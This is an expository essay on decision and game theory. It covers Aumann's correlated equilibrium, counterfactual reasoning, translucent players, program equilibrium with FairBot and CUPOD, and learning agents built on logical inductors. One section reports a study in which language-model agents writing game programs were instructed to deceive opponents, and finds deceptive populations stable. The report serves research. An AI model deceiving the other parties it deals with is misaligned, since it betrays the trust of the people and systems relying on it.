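One attraction of this approach is that players don't have to randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the textbook solution is for both players to choose heads or tails at random. In Aumann's version, each player knows what she will do, and the probabilities of one half describe the other player's beliefs about her choice.

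Aumann expected readers to object that the model takes away the players' freedom, since the state determines each move. He answered that freedom of choice is not the issue, because the model is written from the viewpoint of "an outside observer" who doesn't know what the players will choose. A player needs this viewpoint for part of her reasoning. When Ann hears "yield", she knows that she didn't hear "dare", but Bob doesn't know that. To work out what Bob will do, she still has to consider the state in which she heard "dare".

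Aumann also considers why Ann should use her own move as information in forming beliefs about Bob, when it is hard to see how her choice could help her guess his. He answers that she learns from whatever information led her to the choice, here the referee's word, and not from the choice itself. This resembles the tickle defence in the smoking lesion problem.

### Where the 3.5 comes from

The three-state model can't separate Ann's information from her act, because she yields in exactly the states in which she hears "yield". There is no state in which she hears "yield" and dares, so 3.5 is not her average payoff over any set of states.

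An onlooker could record thousands of games between drivers who follow the referee, and would find that Ann averages 4 when she yields and 7 when she dares. Someone who grouped the possible worlds by what Ann does would get the same two numbers, and would conclude that she should dare whatever the referee tells her. If both drivers took that advice, they would crash every time, and the recorded averages would no longer apply.

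To get 3.5, you take the two states in which Ann yields and change her move but not Bob's behaviour, so the figure is a counterfactual payoff rather than an observed one. Aumann defines rationality in counterfactual terms, comparing a player's expected payoff with what it "would have been had he chosen" differently.

A supporter of world enumeration could reply that, as in XOR blackmail, we should group the worlds by Ann's policy rather than her act. She has four policies.

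| Ann's policy | When she hears "yield" (probability ⅔) | When she hears "dare" (probability ⅓) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow the referee | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| always yield | 4 | 6 | 4.67 |
| always dare | 3.5 | 7 | 4.67 |
| do the opposite | 3.5 | 6 | 4.33 |

This gives the right advice, but only the top row describes anything that happens in the model. The other three rows assume that Bob would still follow the referee if Ann's policy were different, which is the same counterfactual as before.

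Some theorists use the onlooker's numbers instead. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* proposes dependency equilibrium for cases where the players' choices depend on each other probabilistically. In a dependency equilibrium, each player maximises expected utility conditional on her own act. The referee's distribution isn't a dependency equilibrium, because Ann's expected utility is 7 conditional on daring and 4 conditional on yielding. The same distribution is an equilibrium under the other definition because the two definitions make different assumptions about Bob when Ann considers a different move.

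### Must Ann predict herself?

Levi holds that a deliberating agent has no credences about her options, and he argues that this rules out both the common prior and common knowledge of rationality. In Chicken, the common prior gives Ann a credence of ⅔ that she will yield. Once the referee tells her to yield, she is certain that she will. She is therefore certain before she compares the expected payoffs of yielding (4) and daring (3.5), and under the weak thesis daring is no longer open to her.

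Even if the players' shared prior covers only what the referee says, they end up with probabilities for their own moves. Ann knows that she is rational, and she can work out that a rational driver in this game follows the referee. So if she assigns a probability of ⅔ to hearing "yield", she also assigns a probability of ⅔ to yielding.

Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, discusses two earlier critics, Kadane and Larkey. They argued that a player can use expected utility theory to choose a move given her probabilities for the other players' moves, but not to determine what those probabilities should be. Whether the others are rational, or consider her rational, is an empirical question. Levi reports that they concluded that rational players could finish a game without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other standard solution. Aumann thought they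 had overlooked that a rational player must consider how the others reason about her. She does have to consider this, but she may not know how they reason, and the theorem assumes that she does.

Anyone who agrees with Hájek that a deliberating agent can have credences about her own acts can reject Levi's objection. Those who side with Levi may still be able to repair the model. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno suggests that a state should record both the move a player ends up making and her beliefs while she deliberates, which don't include a prediction of her current choice. There could then be two states in which Ann thinks Bob equally likely to yield or dare, one where she yields and we can call her rational, and one where she dares and we can call her irrational. The second is the state missing from the three-state model. But to call her irrational, we still need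 her beliefs about what each move would lead to.

### Whose probabilities are they?

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul criticizes the prior in Aumann's model. He distinguishes two ways of reading the model and argues that neither supports Aumann's claim that equilibrium follows unavoidably from the Bayesian view.

On one reading, the states are only a way of writing down what the players now believe about the game and about each other's beliefs. Suppose Ann has always known what she now knows. She never considered it possible that she would dare, but the state in which she does is on the list because Bob considers it possible. She gives each of Bob's two moves a probability of one half, and nobody in the game assigns the states the probabilities of 1/3. Gul says that on this reading the prior stage is meaningless, and so are the assumption of a common prior and the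 conclusion that the players are in a correlated equilibrium.

On the other reading, there really was an earlier time when Ann and Bob both assigned 1/3 to each state. Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and finds it problematic that the players would have had beliefs about their own actions. If there is a referee, it is easy to imagine this time as the moment before the referee speaks. But Aumann's theorem is meant to cover rational players in general, and most games have no referee.

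Aumann published a reply the same year, defending the common prior with his 1987 argument that differences in people's probabilities should come from differences in their information. He had also written in 1987 that you can sensibly ask an expert what probabilities to have, but not what your tastes should be. This is a reason to think that players with the same information would agree, but it doesn't identify a time when Ann and Bob had the same information.

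Aumann's example shows how much depends on the common prior. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the row player should be able to secure 1. If the players may have different priors, there is an arrangement in which both are rational given their own beliefs and both expect to win 3. Each would gladly pay an outsider 2 to play, and the outsider could keep the 4 because the players' winnings cancel out.

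In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) take the principle that nobody should be open to a sure loss and extend it from one person to a group of players. They find that it supports Aumann's case for correlated equilibrium with a weaker assumption about priors. Others, including Bonanno and Nehring (1996) in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, have tried to restate the common prior for situations without an earlier stage. In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) agrees with Gul that Bayesian rationality doesn't make correlated equilibrium unavoidable. Even if one of these repairs succeeds, it only settles which probabilities go into the comparison between 4 and 3.5, and doesn't justify keeping Bob's behaviour fixed.

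### Moves nobody makes

Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, says that other people's acts are like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". A player's own acts are harder to treat this way. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), Stalnaker says that deliberation requires reasoning about what would happen in various situations, including some that the agent knows will never arise. The cells of a payoff table represent such situations, but he observes that game theorists leave much of the reasoning about them to informal commentary. Aumann came to a similar view, writing in a 1995 paper quoted by Bonanno that one can't discuss rationality without "substantive conditionals and counterfactuals".

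Suppose Ann has heard "yield", and we ask what would have happened if she had dared. Bonanno points out that we can't change a player's move and keep everything else about her the same. If Ann still thinks Bob equally likely to yield or dare, she is no longer rational, because she expects 3.5 from daring and would expect more from yielding. If we keep her rational instead, her beliefs must change, because daring is rational only if she thinks Bob at least ⅔ likely to yield. That takes us to the only state in the model where she dares, in which Bob is certain to yield and she gets 7.

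Aumann keeps her beliefs fixed when considering a different move. The usual defence is that the drivers move at the same time, so her move can't affect his. In a passage that Bonanno quotes, Stalnaker says that players in such a game choose independently, meaning that one player's choice can't influence what the others believe or do. This is a good reason to keep Bob's behaviour fixed, but it is a causal reason, and the list of states and probabilities doesn't include it. Bonanno reports a result by Oliver Board that makes the assumption explicit. If we define rationality by what a player believes would happen if she moved differently, the definition matches Aumann's exactly when players believe that their moves don't influence one another.

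In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might believe that she has chosen to cooperate, that the other player has too, and that he would have defected if she had. Bonanno argues that these beliefs don't violate any principle of logic or coherence. They may be false, but they would be true if the other player were a computer programmed to copy her move.

### Players whose plans may show

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) develops a theory for players who think others might notice if they change their plans. In the paper's example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a large penalty *p*, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which suing is defection. But each firm must discuss its decision with its board, which might leak it. Suppose a firm believes that the other will cooperate, that a plan to sue would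 leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would sue in return if it found out. Cooperating is then worth 0 and suing is worth *r* − *p*ε, so the firm cooperates if *p*ε is greater than *r*. For example, with a reward of $1 million, a penalty of $20 million and a 10% chance of a leak, suing loses $1 million on average.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to people. Cooperating costs you *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*. You intend to cooperate, and you think that the other player will cooperate with probability β. You also think that if you switched to defecting, she would notice with probability α and would then defect herself. Cooperating is worth β*b* − *c*. Defecting saves you the cost, but you receive the benefit only if she would have cooperated and doesn't notice, so it is worth (1 − α)β*b*. Cooperating is better when

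$$\alpha\,\beta\,b > c$$

Here is how this works out with a benefit of $10, a cost of $2 and β = 0.8.

| Chance that she notices (α) | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | $8 |
| 0.25 | $6 | $6 |
| 0.3 | $6 | $5.60 |
| 1 | $6 | $0 |

The top row is standard game theory, where the other player behaves the same whatever you do. The lower rows change only your belief about what she would do if you defected. Since you don't defect, your expected payoff from your actual move is $6 in every row.

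Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in laboratory experiments, and why they cooperate more when the benefit is large and less when the cost is large. Subjects usually play anonymously through computers, so other players can't see signs of guilt. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where they are arguably inappropriate. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. The explanation is plausible, but the formula requires only that α be high enough. A subject who never defects gets no evidence about whether anyone would notice.

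A leak is a causal effect, so a causal decision theorist who believed in it would cooperate too. But Halpern and Pass's formal theory covers more than leaks. For each state, each player and each move she might switch to, a function gives the state that would result. In standard theory, the other players make the same moves in the new state. Halpern and Pass allow any function, so it could also describe psychological twins, where if one had chosen differently, the other would have too, without either causing the other's choice.

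Suppose the players are rational, believe that the others would still be rational if they themselves switched moves, believe that the others believe this, and so on. Halpern and Pass prove that if the function can be anything, these assumptions exclude a move only when its highest possible payoff is less than the lowest possible payoff of some other move, either at the start or after other moves have been excluded in this way. This excludes returning 0 for the program `agent` introduced at the beginning, because returning 0 yields at most 5 and returning 1 yields at least 10. But it excludes neither move in Chicken, or in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, where cooperating can yield $1,000,000 and defecting can yield as little as $1,000. More definite advice requires specifying what the other player would do.

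### What the onlooker can't see

Without any notion of choice, the onlooker with the records can report how often each outcome occurs, what each driver earns on average overall and in the games where she yields, and what Ann should expect of Bob when she hears "yield". The onlooker could also describe players who never compare their options.

Aumann gives an example of a pattern of play that is *not* a correlated equilibrium. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. A coin toss decides which player cooperates while the other defects, so they average 3 each, more than they would get from mutual cooperation. This description is consistent, and two simple machines could play this way forever. To show that rational players wouldn't, we have to add that the player who cooperates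 and gets nothing would have got 1 by defecting.

Chicken shows how far this addition goes beyond the records. Suppose a crash gave each driver 1.5 instead of 0. If the drivers still followed the referee, the records would stay the same, because the drivers never crash. But daring would now be worth (7 + 1.5)/2 = 4.25 to a driver who hears "yield", and she would be irrational to yield for 4. Whether the recorded behaviour is rational therefore depends on the payoff of an outcome that never occurs, and on the assumption that Bob would have done the same if Ann had dared. The payoff is part of the rules of the game, while the assumption about Bob is part of Aumann's definition of rationality and would be false if Bob were a program that had read Ann's code.

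## What happens when two programs read each other's source code?

The main critic in *Decisions are not about changing the world* gave shminux a game to test whether listing possible worlds works with two players. Player 1 picks *x*₁ and player 2 picks *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. Player 1 gets 9*x*₂ − *x*₁ and player 2 gets 10*x*₁ − *x*₂.

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
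| Player 1 picks 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which picking 1 means cooperating. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 9 or 10. The critic made the payoffs unequal because, with equal payoffs, players who reason alike could argue, as the psychological twins did, that they are bound to pick the same number.

Suppose both players decide by listing worlds. Player 1 simulates player 2 to find out what happens if player 1 picks 0. But player 2 works the same way, so the simulated player 2 simulates player 1, which simulates player 2 again. This repeats forever, so neither player ever picks a number.

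### What the four worlds leave out

Shminux replied, correctly, that we can list the possible worlds without simulating anybody, since they are the four cells of the table, but that we need to know more about the players to give those worlds probabilities. If both players are programs that always return 0, the top-left world has probability 1, and if both always return 1, the bottom-right world does. The table gives no reason to expect one pair of programs over the other.

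For players who randomise, he let player 1 pick 0 with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, and multiplied these to get the probability of each world. He added that one combination would be a Nash equilibrium in which each player is indifferent to what the other does. This game has no such combination. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$9(1 - q) - (1 - p)$$

which is 1 higher at *p* = 1 than at *p* = 0, whatever *q* is. Picking 0 therefore strictly dominates, the same goes for player 2, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick 0. Nor is player 1 ever indifferent to player 2's pick, which is worth 9 to it.

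Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the players pick independently. Two programs that always match might return 0 together half the time and 1 together half the time, and no values of *p* and *q* produce that distribution. Shminux left out the mismatched worlds when he discussed the twins, but he kept them here. He also claimed that a player who picks the equilibrium strategy maximises its expected utility whatever type of agent it faces. This is false if the other player is a program that reads player 1's source code and returns 1 only to programs that will return 1. Against that program, player 1 gets 8 by returning 1, but gets nothing by returning 0.

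The critic accepted the list but called its worlds "low-fidelity", because none of them describes the worlds that the other player is listing. Some omission of this kind is unavoidable even with one player, since otherwise every possible world would have to describe every other. Adding more detail might also bring back the infinite loop. Whoever writes player 1's program needs to know how player 2's output will vary with player 1's text, and has to work this out from player 2's text without causing the loop.

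### Comparing the texts

The simplest solution is a program that returns 1 if the other program's text is identical to its own and 0 otherwise, without simulating or analysing the other program. When two copies play each other, both return 1, so player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 9. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this program to papers by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and built a theory around it.

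Tennenholtz's theory is about the people who submit the programs. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of the text-comparing program are a program equilibrium. If player 1 submitted anything else, player 2's program would return 0, and player 1 would get at most 0. If player 2 switched instead, player 2 would likewise fall from 9 to 0 or less. Two programs that ignore their input and always return 0 are also a program equilibrium, so the original game's equilibrium remains, in addition to the new one.

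There are many other equilibria. Tennenholtz's main theorem, as restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what the others can't prevent her from getting. In this game, that minimum is 0 for both players. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which player 1 always returns 1 and player 2 does so only a fifth of the time, which gives player 1 an average of 0.8 and player 2 an average of 9.8. Player 1 accepts this because player 2's program would return 0 to any other text. Program equilibrium can make cooperation stable, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should choose.

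In practice, comparing texts fails if one program has a stray comment that the other lacks. Two people who write the same program in different languages, or with different spacing, also get 0 each.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which looks for a reason to cooperate instead of a matching text. In this game it would be:

```
fairbot(other):
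    search for a proof that other(fairbot) = 1
    if there is one: return 1
    else: return 0
```

When FairBot meets FairBot, each program returns 1 only if it first proves that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first. They expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to return 0.

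Both return 1. Suppose players 1 and 2 submit differently written versions of FairBot. Let *A* be the statement that player 1's version returns 1 against player 2's, and let *B* be the statement that player 2's version returns 1 against player 1's. As before, □ means "it is provable that".

1. If *B* is provable, player 1's program finds a proof and returns 1. So □*B* implies *A*, and in the same way □*A* implies *B*. The theory can establish both facts by reading the two programs.
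2. Suppose "*A* and *B*" is provable. Then *A* is provable and *B* is provable.
3. By step 1, *A* and *B* are then both true. So the theory proves that if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true:

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$$

4. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other returns 1, and returns 1.

The players get 8 and 9. Löb's theorem lets the two programs avoid getting nothing here, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it led an agent to take $5 when it could have had $10. In both cases, a statement is true because a program acts when it finds a proof of it. Slepnev, who wrote the proof-searching program for Newcomb's problem, was also the first to find this argument.

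The proof doesn't use the payoffs, so the inequality that the critic built into the game makes no difference. The programs also don't need to have the same text. They can be in different languages and even search for proofs in different theories, as long as those theories have enough in common. If its theory is sound, FairBot never gets the −1 that goes to a lone cooperator, because it returns 1 only after proving that the other program does too. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium, since if a player replaced one of them with a program that returned 0, the other would return 0 too.

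As player 1 against a program that always returns 1, FairBot gets 8 when it could have had 9 by returning 0. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which returns 1 only if it also finds a proof that the other program would return 0 against a program that always returns 0. PrudentBot gets the 9 against the program that always returns 1, and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. It has to look for the second proof in a stronger theory. Proving that FairBot returns 0 against a program that always returns 0 requires proving that FairBot's search fails, and a consistent theory can't rule out that it proves something false itself.

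### Searches that have to stop

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch gives FairBot a limit of *k* characters per proof and applies his bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ with a subscript for "provable in at most that many characters", and let *p(k)* be a statement about programs with limit *k*. If the theory proves, for every *k*, that

$$\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k)$$

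where *f* is a function that grows fast enough, then it also proves *p(k)* for every *k* above some threshold. Taking *p(k)* to be "FairBot with limit *k* returns 1 against itself" gives mutual cooperation whenever the limit is large enough. The result extends to any two programs for which a sufficiently short proof of the other's cooperation is enough to make them cooperate.

Below the threshold, anything that depends on a proof can fail. With a limit of ten characters, a program can't even prove that the program "return 0" returns 0. Searching in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a programmer could have both programs try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a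 second.

### Programs whose behaviour is hard to guess

FairBot returns 0 unless it proves that the other program returns 1. A program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD (for "cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default, returning 1 unless it proves that the other program returns 0. It never takes advantage of a program that cooperates with it. Even so, two CUPODs get nothing, while two FairBots get 8 and 9, because the argument above works just as well with 0 in place of 1. If "both return 0" is provable, both programs find a proof and return 0, so by Löb's theorem "both return 0" is provable.

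The outcome depends on which action a program takes when it finds a proof, because that is the action a proof can bring about. Most people find this counterintuitive. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the FairBot question. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% still guessed that the programs would defect.

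Another of their programs returns 1 if it proves "if I return 1, the other program returns 1". Like Slepnev's proof-searching agent, it reasons from a supposition about its own output, and the "if" is again a material conditional. A spurious proof would rely on the program returning 0, but the program returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof, so in a sound theory, any proof it finds is genuine and the other program cooperates. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, and the program also cooperates with FairBot.

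Löb's theorem doesn't help when FairBot meets CUPOD, because neither program's proof would make its own conclusion true. FairBot would cooperate if it found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD would defect if it found a proof that FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. They noted that the symmetry between the programs doesn't prove that the two act oppositely, because swapping cooperation and defection in the programs doesn't swap them in the rules for checking proofs.

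Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, close the gap with a proof system that has two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. Swapping the symbols turns any proof into another of the same length, so FairBot's and CUPOD's searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which a sound theory rules out for FairBot. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. If player 1 submitted FairBot, player 1 would get 9 and player 2 would lose 1.

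A computer has checked this proof, but the proof covers only their system. If programs referred to the two actions as the numbers 0 and 1, swapping those numbers would make some true arithmetic statements false, and the argument would need repair.

Some pairings are still open even in the new system. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's. No such proof exists for FairBot, so the program cooperates with it. FairBot would cooperate too if it could prove this, but it would have to prove, within its own limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Such a proof can be longer than anything the search examined, and whether one fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem about how long proofs have to be. So nobody knows whether FairBot, as player 1, gets 8 by cooperating or 9 by defecting after it fails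 to find the proof.

### Simulations that end by chance

If the other program is a large neural network, there may be little anyone can prove about it, but one can still run it. Cooper and colleagues describe Oesterheld's (2019) method for doing this without the infinite loop.

```
grounded(other):
    with probability ε: return 1
    otherwise: return other(grounded)
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Player 1's program has a 10% chance of returning 1 immediately. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which also has a 10% chance of returning 1 immediately and otherwise runs player 1's program again. The chain stops with probability 1, after nine simulations on average. The copy that ends the chain returns 1, so the copy running it also returns 1, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always return 1, for payoffs of 8 and 9.

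Suppose player 1 instead submits a program that always returns 0. Player 2's program returns 1 with probability ε and otherwise copies the 0, so player 1 gets 9ε on average.

| ε | Simulations on average when both submit `grounded` | Player 1 gets by submitting `grounded` | Player 1 gets by always returning 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
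| 0.9 | 0.11 | 8 | 8.1 |

Player 1 does best by always cooperating as long as ε is below 8/9. A program that returns 1 with probability *r* earns 9ε + *r*(8 − 9ε), which is then highest at *r* = 1. Unlike FairBot, `grounded` can be exploited, but it loses only ε on average to a program that always returns 0. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes `grounded` take longer to run.

With three players, the method requires each program to simulate the other two, and each simulated program to do the same, so every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is less than one half, the simulations can multiply forever. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, limits the number of simulations, but a program that sees its opponent defect may then be unable to tell whether the opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

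Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it computes every earlier round by running all the programs on the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Those programs get lower counts, so the nested simulations can't go deeper than the original count. A simulated program has no way to detect how many rounds come after its own, so it can't behave well only in simulations.

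With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Without it, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, and which ones they can sustain is an open question.

### When the text can mislead

All of these programs depend on the other player's text showing what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information. Suppose each player could always swap her program for one that looks the same to her opponent but returns any number she chooses. They prove that, if neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the original game. In the critic's game, both programs would return 0. Reading the other program therefore supports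 cooperation only to the extent that defecting changes the information the other program gets.

The researchers worked out the outcome of every pairing of eight programs, with full information, in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If players may randomise over the eight programs, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the programs always cooperate, and in the second, they always defect. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium in which both programs cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

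They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, although always defecting is also an equilibrium. FairBot usually survived alongside unconditional cooperators. In that mix the cooperators earn as much as FairBot, but a defector could invade them. These results depend on which programs are in the set. With ten programs instead of the original eight, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight also depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed, 95.9% of populations drawn from the original set reach full cooperation.

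### Language models that write the programs

People designed the programs in these studies, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them. They first tested whether models could read such code by having them predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code.

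Cooperation in the critic's game wouldn't need perfect reading. Suppose player 2's program returns 1 when it predicts that player 1's program will, and the prediction is right 88% of the time whether player 1's program returns 1 or 0. Player 1 then averages 9 × 0.88 − 1 = 6.92 by returning 1 and 9 × 0.12 = 1.08 by returning 0. Returning 1 is better at any accuracy above 5/9. The test doesn't measure this kind of prediction, though, because none of the 239 programs had to respond to an opponent that was reading it.

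In the main experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten meta-rounds of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, an agent could see its opponent's previous program, and the programs could read each other while running. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

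The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round, and much less after that. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that respond to the opponent's past moves, much like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. When the researchers projected the payoffs forward, populations of non-deceptive agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where agents collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

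This is weak evidence about program equilibrium. In a repeated game, a program can punish defection without reading any code, so the drop in code-reading may only show that the agents had an easier way to enforce cooperation. The players in the critic's game play only once, so they can't use that method. In an earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not reach cooperation. The models in the 2025 study are also no longer the strongest, and newer ones may well read and write this kind of code better.

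### Who is choosing?

FairBot doesn't compare the payoffs of returning 0 and returning 1. Its code contains no payoffs, so it would behave the same way even if cooperating ruined both players. The same is true of the text-comparing program, CUPOD and `grounded`. Each conditions its output on another program, but none ranks its options. The ranking appears in the definition of program equilibrium, which requires that no *player* would gain by submitting a different program. Critch and colleagues therefore distinguish the game that the programs play from the game that their designers play. They add that it makes little sense to treat designers as being in equilibrium if the designers can't predict the outcome of a single match, which is often the case with programs like these.

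The designers' question avoids the main difficulty with logical counterfactuals. To find out what player 1 would have got by submitting "always return 0", we can run that program, without imagining that FairBot returns something it doesn't. Taylor proposed that a robot that acted differently would have had different code, and then had to explain where that code would have come from. Here the rules explain it, because the player could have submitted a different program.

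A causal decision theorist could also justify submitting FairBot. Player 2's program reads player 1's text before it returns anything, so the submission helps to cause the cooperation. Critch observes that a program benefits through its opponent's reading of its code, which happens before the program returns its own cooperative output. FairBot's output therefore comes too late to cause player 2's cooperation, and someone who reasoned causally at the moment of output would return 0.

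The observer's view can accommodate much of this if we list pairs of programs instead of the four worlds in shminux's reply.

| Player 1 submits | Player 2 submits "always 0" | Player 2 submits "always 1" | Player 2 submits FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always 0" | 0, 0 | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |
| "always 1" | −1, 10 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |
| FairBot | 0, 0 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |

If FairBot's limit is large enough, each cell is a mathematical fact about two fixed programs. A cell is an equilibrium if player 1's payoff is the highest in its column and player 2's is the highest in its row. Two cells meet this test: the one where both programs always return 0 and the one where both are FairBot. An observer can describe all this without the word "choice". In Chicken, the payoff from disobeying the referee rested on an assumption about Bob that wasn't in the records. Here, player 2's code determines what the program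 would do with a text it never receives, so anyone can check.

The list gives no reason to compare cells within a column. Suppose people who submit "always 0" mostly meet people who submit "always 1", while people who submit FairBot meet each other. Grouping the matches by player 1's program would show "always 0" earning nearly 9 and FairBot earning 8. Yet a FairBot player who switched to "always 0" would earn 0 against the opponents she actually meets. Holding the other program fixed, as the definition of equilibrium does, rests on the same causal assumption as holding Bob's move fixed in Chicken.

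Shminux could add that the people who submit programs are automata too, and only find out which program they are going to submit. Suppose we replace player 1 with a program that reads the table and submits a text. That program needs a rule for comparing rows, although it will submit only one of them. If it has the information that player 2 has submitted FairBot, it can compare the rows by looking up the result of each. If player 2 is also a program that picks a text, and each can read the other before picking, they are playing the critic's game again with more options, and they need a way to avoid simulating each other forever.

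## Can an agent learn its own actions from data like any other fact?

If deciding is only finding out which world is actual, a programmer could implement `agent` as a learner that assigns a probability to everything it might observe, including its own output, and updates those probabilities as data comes in. The learner would also need a rule for turning probabilities into an output, and the obvious choice is the evidential formula.

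That formula divides by the probability of the act. Once the learner is certain that it won't return 1, that probability is zero, so the expected utility of returning 1 is undefined. Small probabilities cause trouble too. Suppose the learner thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it will return 1, and its probability for "returns 1 and earns 10" is off by 0.0005. Dividing by 0.001 turns that into an error of 0.5. *Musings on Exploration* makes the general point that such errors grow as the probability of the act shrinks, so the learner's estimates are worst for the acts it rarely performs.

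### A market that prices the agent's own acts

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Roughly, the prices must prevent any efficiently computable trading strategy with a limited tolerance for risk from making unlimited profits. "`agent` returns 1" is a mathematical statement, so this market can price it like any other.

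In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses such a market to decide. The agent takes whichever amount has the higher expected value, conditional on taking it. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 every time.

One trader could start with most of the money in the market and spend it all on conditional contracts, which are void if their condition turns out false. Its trades push the market's value for taking $5 to 5 and its value for taking $10 to, say, 0. The agent looks at these prices and takes the $5. The contracts about the $5 were accurate and the contracts about the $10 are void, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same tomorrow.

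The agent can collect data forever and never get any about taking the $10. A reader suggested making the market treat every action as at least slightly probable, but this wouldn't make the trader lose money unless the agent actually took the $10. Another remedy is to give probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved. That works here, since it is easy to prove that taking $10 yields $10. But the market was meant to handle problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

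### Acting at random to find out

The usual remedy is to have the agent take each act at random with some small probability ε. When it takes the $10 at random, the contracts about the $10 come into force and the rich trader loses money on its mistaken bets. The agent then learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

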